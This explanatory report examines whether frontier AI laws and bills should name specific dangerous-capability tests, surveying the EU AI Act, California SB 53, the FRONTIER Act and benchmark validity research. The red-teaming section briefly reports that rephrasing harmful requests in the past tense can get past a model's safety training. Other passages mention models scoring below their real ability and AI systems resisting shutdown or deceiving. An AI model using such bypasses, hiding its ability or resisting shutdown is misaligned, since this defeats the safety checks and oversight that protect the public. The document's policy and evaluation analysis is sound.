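# Should the law name the tests that frontier AI developers must run?

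## What would it mean to write an AI test into law?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and a small number of companies build them. A model that can help a biologist or a security engineer may also help someone who wants to make a weapon or break into a network. The companies therefore test their models for such abilities before release, and governments have begun to require these tests. Anyone drafting such a requirement has to decide how much of the test to put into the legal text. The options range from naming a particular test and the score a model must get to requiring only that the company publish whatever testing it chose to do.

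### What counts as a test

An evaluation is any structured procedure for finding out what an AI model can or will do. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One example is GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has analysed the scores of 22 frontier models on it and two other benchmarks. Benchmarks are the easiest kind of test to write into a statute because they take little work to repeat and produce a number.

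Red-teaming is looser, because experts attack a model to find its failures and change their approach as they learn how it responds. Researchers have found, for instance, that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get past a model's safety training (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research with over 100 contributors). According to the report, the outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. Government testers treat the two methods as separate, and NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI testing bodies, leaves red-teaming out of its best-practice document on evaluations.

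Red-teaming also usually ends once the model produces harmful text, and the reports rarely compare that text with what a determined person could have found through a search engine (*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, 2026). A human uplift study makes this comparison by giving the same task to people with and without the model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, across eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

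All of that work took place on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a laboratory, where novices attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Trials like this need volunteers, supervisors and bench space, so running one for every release would be impractical for a developer.

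A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons, cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. It can use any of the methods above. In 2025 several companies tested whether new models could give novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon. These were rule-out tests, in which a model's failure counts as evidence that the danger is absent. Bengio and colleagues report that the tests could not rule out such help, and the companies released the models with extra safeguards.

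### Where the law can fix a test, and who can change it

"Law" covers several layers of text. The top layer is statute, which only the legislature can amend. Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

Agency regulation sits one level below the statute and is issued by a government body under powers the statute gives it. The agency can revise its rules without going back to the legislature, but doing so takes time. In the United States, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), criteria for certifying AI models would probably count as substantive rules, so the agency would have to publish a draft and take public comments before adopting or changing them. Rules that involve military or foreign affairs, or that respond to an emergency, may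 be exempt from this requirement.

Official codes and technical standards form a third layer. Experts, companies and officials usually write them together, and a statute can accept compliance with them as one way to meet a broader duty. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice works like this. To change a code or standard, the body that wrote it must agree, and a public authority must often approve the change.

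Guidance is the lowest layer and the easiest to change, because the office that issued it can issue a new version. It binds nobody unless another legal text refers to it. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within NIST, published draft guidance on running benchmarks and gave the public 60 days to comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the practices as voluntary and preliminary.

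### Five degrees of specification

How much a legal text says about testing is separate from the layer it sits in. Suppose a university has built a benchmark called the Pipette Test, which has 200 questions about laboratory work with viruses. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a low score is reassuring. A law on biological risk could deal with the test in five ways.

| Degree | What the law would require | What the developer still decides |
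|---|---|---|
| 1. Test and pass mark named | Run the Pipette Test before release, and do not release a model that scores above 30. | How hard to push the model during the test |
| 2. Test named | Run the Pipette Test before release and send the regulator the score. | How hard to push the model, and what to do about the score |
| 3. Risk named | Find out whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The Pipette Test is one option among many. | Which test to run, how well to run it, and how to read the result |
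| 4. Quality of testing named | Test for biological risk with qualified staff, enough time and computing power, and methods that meet the current scientific standard. The Pipette Test will do only if it meets that standard. | Which test to run, so long as the choice stands up to scrutiny |
| 5. Disclosure only | Publish an account of any testing done. A company that ran only the Pipette Test reports that, and a company that ran nothing reports that too. | Whether to test at all |

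The first two degrees involve a named test, in which the legal text identifies the evaluation, the metric or the pass mark. The third and fourth create an open testing duty, in which the developer must test, but the developer or an outside evaluator chooses the method.

The scale runs from more detail to less, but a more detailed requirement is not necessarily stricter. A company could fully satisfy the second degree by asking a model the 200 questions once, with no tools and no attempt to draw out its best work, and recording a score of 12. Testing the model this way might well breach the fourth degree. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for developers following the EU code that illustrates what the fourth degree involves. The template has headings for qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources, suitable evaluations and rigorous conduct, but leaves the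 choice of test open.

The fourth degree refers to a scientific standard, so somebody has to know what that standard is. The EU's AI Act requires evaluation by protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", yet *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that no biosecurity evaluation currently commands consensus among scientists. Opponents of named tests can cite this as proof that no test is fit to name, but it is as much a problem for a law that relies on an agreed state of the art.

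A single regime can also use different degrees of specificity in its statute, regulations and guidance. The statute might name only the risk, an agency regulation might name the Pipette Test, and guidance might explain how to run it. This possibility is missing from much of the public argument about "naming tests".

### The argument against naming

1. The available tests do not reliably measure the dangers that concern the law.
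2. Tests change faster than a legislature can amend a statute.
3. A test named in a statute draws effort away from better tests.
4. A statute that names a test will therefore soon oblige developers to run a poor one, and give them less reason to run a good one.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, gave an early statement of the first premise in its essay *We need a science of evals* (2024). The essay cited work in which small changes to the format of a prompt changed the scores of open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. Apollo compared the field to aviation. Early pioneers were trying to get aircraft to fly at all, and the industry settled on basic norms between about 1920 and 1950. Only after about 1960 did it have statistically grounded standards that detailed law could enforce. Apollo considered a field "ready for law" when people widely agree on the techniques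 and know what follows from any given result. It placed dangerous-capability testing near the start of this process.

Readers of the essay raised two objections that still matter. One was that a modest amount of extra training on similar questions would remove much of the sensitivity to format, so the 76-point figure reflects careless testing more than a problem with testing itself. The other was that a rule-out test has to show that a model *cannot* do something, however cleverly a person asks, which is much harder than showing that a plane can do something, such as fly a given distance safely. The comparison with aviation may therefore make AI testing look easier than it is.

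Evidence from 2026 suggests the field has made only limited progress. In January, NIST described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". Bengio and colleagues describe multiple-choice benchmarks that models can answer through shortcuts, and experiments in which models scored below their real ability.

The main support for the second premise is that AI progresses month to month, while legislation takes years. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) attributes the EU's reluctance to define evaluation closely to the same concern that detailed rules on such a technical and fast-moving subject would be fragile and soon obsolete. This premise counts most against statutes, less against regulations, and very little against guidance.

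The third premise has the least support. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that premature regulation may lock in early designs and stifle experimentation, and Bengio and colleagues mention the risk of entrenching ineffective measures, but both remarks are about early regulation in general. A law that requires the Pipette Test doesn't forbid a company to run five better ones. The required test would crowd those out only if skilled testers are scarce and it uses up their time, or if a pass gives the company legal cover and so removes its reason to look further.

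### The argument for naming

1. A developer gains from a weak test, because a strong one may delay or prevent a release.
2. Outsiders cannot easily tell a weak test from a strong one.
3. A duty to test by a method of the developer's own choosing therefore binds little.
4. The law should therefore fix the test itself.

Bengio and colleagues give grounds for the first two premises. Much of the harm from an AI model would fall on third parties rather than the developer, and a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. The developer also knows how its model performed on internal evaluations, but much of that information is never shared outside the company. These incentives tempt companies to test less and disclose less, but the premises alone don't show whether companies do so.

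A count of existing rules gives the third premise some support. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Six of these provisions were in binding law, and only two of those six, one in the EU and one in South Korea, required the company that built the model to evaluate it. Self-assessment was the most common arrangement. The count shows that binding duties are rare, but it does not show that a binding duty with an open method fails once a country has one, which the premise requires.

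It also may not follow that the law should name the test. If the problem is that developers choose lenient tests and nobody can check, a legislature could specify the test, but it could also require an outside evaluator or let an agency choose the test. Someone can consistently believe both that today's tests are poor and short-lived and that companies left to themselves will pick the easy ones. These beliefs lead to conflicting conclusions only if the sole options are a test named in law and the developer's free choice.

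### Who holds what

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would fall under any such law, has made the plainest case against naming tests. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) opposed rigid government standards because "evaluation methods become outdated within months". It proposed instead that the largest developers publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce serious risks, and release a summary of tests and results with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. The proposal is close to the fifth degree but has an element of the third, since the framework would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms as well as models acting against their developers' intentions. In December 2025 Anthropic was still asking for flexible standards.

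Six months later, the company had changed its view. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, calls transparency alone "no longer sufficient" and asks for government power to block or deter dangerous releases. A longer paper, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), gives the details. Its proposed duties would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Those developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would also have to publish their methods and results, and report on their overall level of risk every six months. Developers that failed to run a required evaluation would face civil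 penalties.

The paper names no test. The developer's own framework would state which standards and evaluations it relies on, which puts the proposal at the third degree. The new element is a requirement for outside review. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to engage an independent evaluator and provide access to its most capable models and to unredacted reports. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's reasoning, including any disagreements. Anthropic recognises that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. An agency could also keep the implementing guidance up to date. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's position on who should examine the testing changed considerably, but its position on who should choose the test hardly changed.

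A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that leaked in October 2026, offers less than the June paper. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price, which the June paper was meant to prevent. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the bill's wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

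The opposing camp wants the government to set the standards. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the US Senate. The organisations included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which published the letter (ARI 2026). The signatories asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory, enforceable safety standards, and to require independent audits of AI models. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow.

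The letter names no tests and does not ask Congress to name any. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (July 2026), by ARI, one of the signatories, describes an arrangement in which developers would contribute their expertise and federal agencies would make the final decisions on the standards. Government would at first do the independent checking itself, because no private market for it exists yet. The bills before Congress divide the work similarly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three in which a new regulator inside the Commerce Department would set up the evaluations.

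In such a system, the government can decide whether companies must run the Pipette Test even if the statute doesn't mention it. The regulator would choose among the same five degrees when it wrote its own rules. It could require the Pipette Test one year and replace it the next without a vote in Congress.

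## Do frontier AI laws and bills name the tests developers must run?

No frontier AI statute enacted by December 2026 names a particular test or a score that a model must reach, and the main American bills appear not to either. Legislators have instead decided matters such as which risks a developer must look for, how good the testing must be and who reviews it. Depending on those decisions, a duty to test without named tests can constrain a developer tightly or barely at all.

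### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The Act names this one type of test but leaves open who attacks the model, for how long and with what tools.

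The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is much more detailed. It lists question sets, task-based evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies and simulations, among other methods, and the developer picks the ones that suit the risk. Most of the detail concerns the quality of the evaluations, which must be rigorous and reproducible. The developer must also put enough work into elicitation to match what a realistic attacker could manage. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time. Independent external evaluators must test the model too, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

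A company that signs the Code also decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that limit. Regulators can question the limit the company chooses.

The Code binds only its signatories, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but this doesn't create a legal presumption that they have complied. Only a harmonised standard does that, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. A harmonised standard is a technical standard written by the European standards bodies and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must show the European Commission that it meets Article 55 by other adequate means.

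The Commission's AI Office supervises all of this. It can demand documents and run its own evaluations, and the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that chose the Pipette Test, ran it once and recorded a reassuring score would have to defend that choice to the AI Office.

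### American state laws

The American rules began in the states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a Trump administration that focused on removing regulation it considered a burden on the AI industry, while the states kept passing their own AI laws.

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Its final text left developers to define the safety tests. Each developer of a covered model would have had to write a safety and security protocol that identified a testing procedure. The procedure had to be a reasonable way of finding out whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. An early draft referred to benchmarks, but only to help decide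 which models the bill covered, and it didn't name any.

SB 1047 did not name any tests, but it would have imposed other duties that someone could find too prescriptive. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm.

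California's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. It must also explain how the company uses outside assessors, though SB 53 does not require it to hire any. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

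SB 53 sets no quality standard for the tests, but it requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework said it would run the Pipette Test and hold back any model scoring above 30, California could penalise the company for failing to do so. The test and pass mark would then have legal consequences, but the company would have chosen both and could replace them by publishing the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore sits at the fifth degree of specification, with an element of the third because it names the catastrophic risks that the framework must address.

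New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to describe their testing procedures in detail. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's law, which centres on a published framework. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

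Illinois followed with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under any such law, a developer's framework may contain tests, but the developer makes the initial choice of tests.

### South Korea and the other middle powers

The twenty jurisdictions in the mapping are "AI middle powers", which its researchers define as economies with influence over AI rules but no frontier developer. The study excludes the United States and China. Of the 136 evaluation provisions mentioned in the previous section, only six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. Of the other four, two require no evaluation, and a third has the European Commission carry out the evaluation itself.

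Some binding provisions have little to do with frontier testing. The last of the six, for example, is a Brazilian judicial resolution that requires audits of impact assessments for AI used in courts.

South Korea is the hardest case to classify. The mapping counts Article 30 of its AI framework act as a binding duty that reaches the company that built the model, yet the study's abstract reports no binding evaluation duty on a model developer anywhere outside the EU. The wording of Article 30 helps explain the contradiction. It is binding law, but it only requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, for example in health care or energy, to make an effort to obtain verification or certification beforehand. A company that tried and failed to get certified would arguably have complied. State bodies must give preference to certified products when they buy such systems.

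Article 32 of the same act is firmer. It requires the company behind any system above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. According to the mapping, the Korean act refers to broader concerns, such as critical infrastructure, public health and fundamental rights, and doesn't name any of the catastrophic risks that dominate the American debate.

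The legal texts in the sample, both binding and non-binding, name sixteen mechanisms, including safety testing, red-teaming, audits and certification. Safety testing is the most common, with 21 provisions. The great majority of provisions name a mechanism without giving a benchmark, a threshold or a condition for failure. Human uplift testing appears only twice, in the EU Code and in a British document on how the UK AI Security Institute evaluates models. Ninety provisions involve self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party; some offer both.

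The provisions closest to named tests are all in documents that don't bind frontier developers. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit lists specific technical attacks to try on a system, and one of the country's policy frameworks proposes a baseline set of required safety tests. Officials in New South Wales must assess whether an AI system resists being shut down or shows signs of deception, but only for the state government's own use of AI. Japan includes testing requirements in the check sheets that government departments use when they buy generative AI, with a new check after each major model update. Singapore and New South Wales were more specific in documents that were advisory or applied only to the state itself, which suggests that governments find it easier to name tests when a mistake can't block a company's product.

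The researchers recorded one provision per section of a document, so a long guidance document adds more to the total count than a short statute. They also chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately and warn against generalising from them. The main finding for this section doesn't depend on the total or the sample, because it concerns the few binding provisions, which anyone can read individually.

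### Government testing in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The first serious proposal in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would not let developers choose the tests. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would create an evaluation programme inside the Department of Energy. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market.

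The bill lists dangers the department must test for, including loss of control and use by hostile actors. The department would choose the tests, but they must at least match the methods that people are likely to use to get round a model's safeguards. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, but no test score would automatically keep a model off the market. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent system to Congress.

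The bill shows that a legislature can be strict about testing without naming a test. It also hasn't advanced. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, September 2026) listed a Hawley safety bill among three AI proposals before Congress, none of which had a timetable for a vote.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license the testers

The FRONTIER Act has the most developed answer to the problem of outdated tests. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). An earlier bill, the Great American AI Act, included a voluntary federal programme for testing models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act goes further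 and would make outside assessment compulsory for the biggest companies.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require all frontier developers to publish a report with each new model, including any catastrophic-risk assessments they had made and the results. Large developers would also need a frontier AI framework containing the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer", much as in California. They would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed the framework.

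That audit can miss inadequate testing. Suppose a company's framework relies entirely on one run of the Pipette Test, without tools or any attempt at elicitation, and the company runs the test as described. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its framework should find nothing wrong.

The bill fills this gap for the very largest developers by adding a second kind of reviewer, the independent verification organisation. It would judge whether a company's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate, so it could reject a framework that the compliance auditor had passed. The review would cover models the company uses internally as well as those it releases.

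A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit a plan setting out the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposed to use. The plan would also have to explain:

- how the organisation would make sure that those methods "keep pace" with changes in frontier AI
- how it would order corrections when it found a problem, and check that the developer had made them
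- who would do the work, including any subcontractors, and what technical qualifications they had.

The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on the decision.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence on finding that the "evolution of technology" has made its methods "obsolete" for checking that developers have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Other grounds include submitting a misleading plan, losing independence, and departing from the plan in a way that seriously impairs the verifier's work.

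Suppose a verifier's approved plan includes the Pipette Test. At first the test might be a reasonable check on whether a model knows enough virology to be dangerous. Two years later, models might be operating laboratory equipment, and 200 written questions would miss most of what mattered. The verifier would have to apply the updating method in its own plan and adopt a better test. If it kept using the old one, it could lose its licence without Congress amending the statute.

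The bill also gives verifiers a reason to choose demanding tests from the start. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. But the developer would choose which licensed verifier to hire. Whether a verifier would worry more about losing its licence than losing a client depends on how the agency used its powers.

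The July text doesn't fit neatly on the five-degree scale. The bill itself names the risk and requires adequate methods, which puts the verifier's duty at the fourth degree. But each verifier's approved plan would name specific benchmarks, and a verifier that departed from its plan could lose its licence. Named tests would therefore bind each verifier through its own licence. Two verifiers could use different lists of tests, and either could change its list without the other having to do the same.

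Regulations could also name a test. The Under Secretary would have to issue regulations containing "minimum requirements for assessments", and that phrase would not stop the agency from requiring every verifier to run the same test. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes the agency's rulemaking power as "narrow", so a developer might challenge a very detailed rule. Still, the bill's text gives the agency the power to set a common minimum.

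The bill is much less definite about what counts as a pass. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which no benchmark can measure directly. A verifier who found that a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon would still have to weigh this against the model's expected value to medical research.

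If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the summary, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

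### What happened to the July text

The July bill would also have barred states from imposing their own new obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. In September, the organisations behind the ARI letter asked the Senate to let states add to any federal rules.

Trahan then revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal partner. Targeted News Service reported that she released a summary of the new version on 19 November and promised the full text later. By 4 December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill no longer overrode stronger state laws. It still relied on independent verification organisations and set no binding federal safety standards.

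That account confirms that the verifiers remained in the bill, but leaves unclear whether they would still need approval for their benchmarks or lose their licences for using obsolete methods. These clauses matter more than the general idea of outside verification. Without them, the bill would lose most of its protection against outdated methods, because a verifier could keep using an old test for as long as its clients were happy with it.

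### Stronger government control

Two other proposals from late 2026 would give the government a larger role. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing system. As in the FRONTIER Act, independent verification organisations would carry out the assessments, within a system set up by a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

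The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

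SAFE comes closest to what opponents of named tests fear, because a government safety standard could easily include a required test and a pass mark. The sponsors seem aware of the problem. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Jacobs described the bill as designed to adapt as the technology changes. How well it adapts would depend on how quickly the agency revised its standards. Even the first standards would take some time to arrive, since most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after enactment.

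By contrast, Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would bar the Commerce Department from setting standards, so an official could not impose a named test even through regulation. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

The Trump administration has been running a system outside statute that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes as licensing in all but name. As of October, the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered and could not check whether it named particular tests. The administration can change unpublished rules quickly, without waiting for legislation, but nobody outside the process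 can judge whether the tests are any good.

### The laws and bills side by side

The table shows how specific each law or bill is about the tests developers must run. Where a bill leaves the choice of tests to a regulator, the regulator's rules could be more specific.

| Law or bill | Degree | Who chooses the test | Quality required | Who checks | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
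| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | 4 | Developer | State of the art, including adversarial testing | AI Office | The Commission can order safeguards or withdrawal |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | 4 | Developer, from an open list of methods | Rigorous, reproducible and well elicited | External evaluators in most cases, and the AI Office | Developer must not proceed while the risk exceeds its own limit |
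| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | 5, with elements of 3 | Developer, through its framework | California sets none | State authorities | In California, whatever the developer's framework provides |
| South Korea, Article 30 (in force) | Closest to 3 | Verification or certification body | Left to that body | The same body | No certificate, and no preference in state purchasing |
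| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3, with elements of 4 | Developer | Reasonable and repeatable | Annual outside auditor | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (proposed) | 3, with elements of 4 | Department of Energy | At least a match for likely real-world attacks | Department of Energy | No automatic ban |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (proposed) | 3 for developers, 4 for verifiers | Developer, then a licensed verifier | Adequate and up to date | Verifier, under a federal licence | Corrections, or an emergency order if the risk is imminent |
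| FRONTIER Act, revised (proposed) | 4 if the July licensing terms remain | Developer and verifier | No binding federal safety standard | Verifier | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Left to the regulator | Regulator and verifiers | Set by the regulator | Verifiers and the regulator | No approval, so no release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Left to the regulator | Government | Set by the government | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary can block release |
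| Anthropic's draft (leaked) | No more specific than 3 | Developer or its evaluator | No standard from the Commerce Department | Evaluators who certify themselves | Harder to block than today, in Hashim's view |

### How far the fear of named tests applies

No law or bill falls in the first two degrees of the scale. Legislators who wanted strict rules turned to outside evaluators, licences or the power to block a release, and left the choice of tests to someone who could change them. The people who write these laws have therefore already accepted the argument against naming tests, or at least none of them has chosen to go against it.

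Supporters of particular bills still argue against rigid rules. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, backed the FRONTIER Act in a statement carried by Capitol Releases and warned, "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." This is a reasonable argument for licensed verifiers, but it is misleading about the competing proposals, because SAFE and MONITOR would also leave the details to bodies that can revise them.

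The fear that tests will become outdated is more justified for rules made below the level of statute. A European harmonised standard could specify a benchmark, and developers would have a strong incentive to use it because complying with the standard would bring a legal presumption of conformity, which the Code does not offer. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements under the FRONTIER Act and the government's safety standards under SAFE could have a similar effect. In each case, an outdated test could stay in place for years if the responsible body was slow or short of staff. But Congress or the European Parliament would not have to act to remove it, so the danger is smaller than opponents of named tests usually suggest.

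For now, the more common problem is that laws leave the tests unspecified. A company covered by SB 53 can decide which test to run and which result should concern it. Most of the provisions in the twenty-jurisdiction mapping only require or recommend some kind of test and don't define what counts as failing.

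## Do dangerous-capability tests measure the risk the law cares about?

Frontier AI laws are about catastrophes, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Nobody can measure the chance of such an event directly, so tests measure something easier to observe, such as how many virology questions a model answers correctly. Someone then has to infer the danger from the score.

### From a score to a legal judgement

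Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Suppose the Pipette Test is meant to measure practical skill in virology, but its correct answers tend to be the longest ones. The test would have low construct validity, because a model could get a high score by picking long answers. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a test gives the same result. On an unreliable test, a model might score 27 on Monday and 34 on Tuesday, which would put it on both sides of a pass mark of 30. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts what happens outside the test, such as whether people who use high-scoring models get further in a laboratory.

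A regulator who wants to restrict a model because of its score has to accept a series of claims:

1. The model scored 85 on the Pipette Test.
2. It therefore knows a great deal about laboratory work with viruses.
3. It can use that knowledge to solve the problems that come up in a real experiment.
4. A novice with the model gets further in the laboratory than a novice with a search engine.
5. Someone who wants to start an outbreak is therefore more likely to manage it.
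6. The added risk is more than the law allows.

Each claim can be true while the next one is false. The last also depends partly on a political judgement about how much risk the public should accept in return for the model's benefits, and better testing would not remove the need for that judgement.

### What benchmark scores measure

Research on benchmarks gives reasons to doubt that the second claim follows from the first. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. For example, some benchmarks test for "harmlessness", which researchers define in different ways. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and fewer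 than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. This omission matters if a law sets a pass mark. If the Pipette Test's 200 questions are a random sample of all the questions its writers could have asked, the score of a model that would get 30% of the full pool right has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The model would score between roughly 24% and 36% on 95% of possible versions of the test. Two models that scored 28% and 33% might be equally able, but a pass mark between those scores would let the developer release only one of them.

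Real benchmarks are often further from a random sample than this. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took their questions entirely from readily available datasets. They give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

In the review, two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, and most of the benchmarks cover ordinary subjects such as reasoning and writing code. The review describes common practice in the field and doesn't prove that any particular weapons test is bad.

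In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks with the same stated subject ranked the models in the same order. Safety benchmarks often did not. Some of them may be invalid, or their designers may have had different but reasonable ideas of the same concept. Different ideas of the concept are a less convincing explanation for the result on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias. Its accuracy score tracked tests of reasoning more closely than it tracked other tests of bias. Companies often report that score as their only bias result, and a law that named it would largely have been requiring a reasoning test.

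Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, can go wrong in more places. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) divides such a test into three stages, which are writing the tasks, simulating the users or surroundings, and judging the outcome. If these stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the whole test preserves at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. This formula is a rule of thumb that assumes the errors are independent, and Caban couldn't quantify the judging stage for any of the benchmarks examined.

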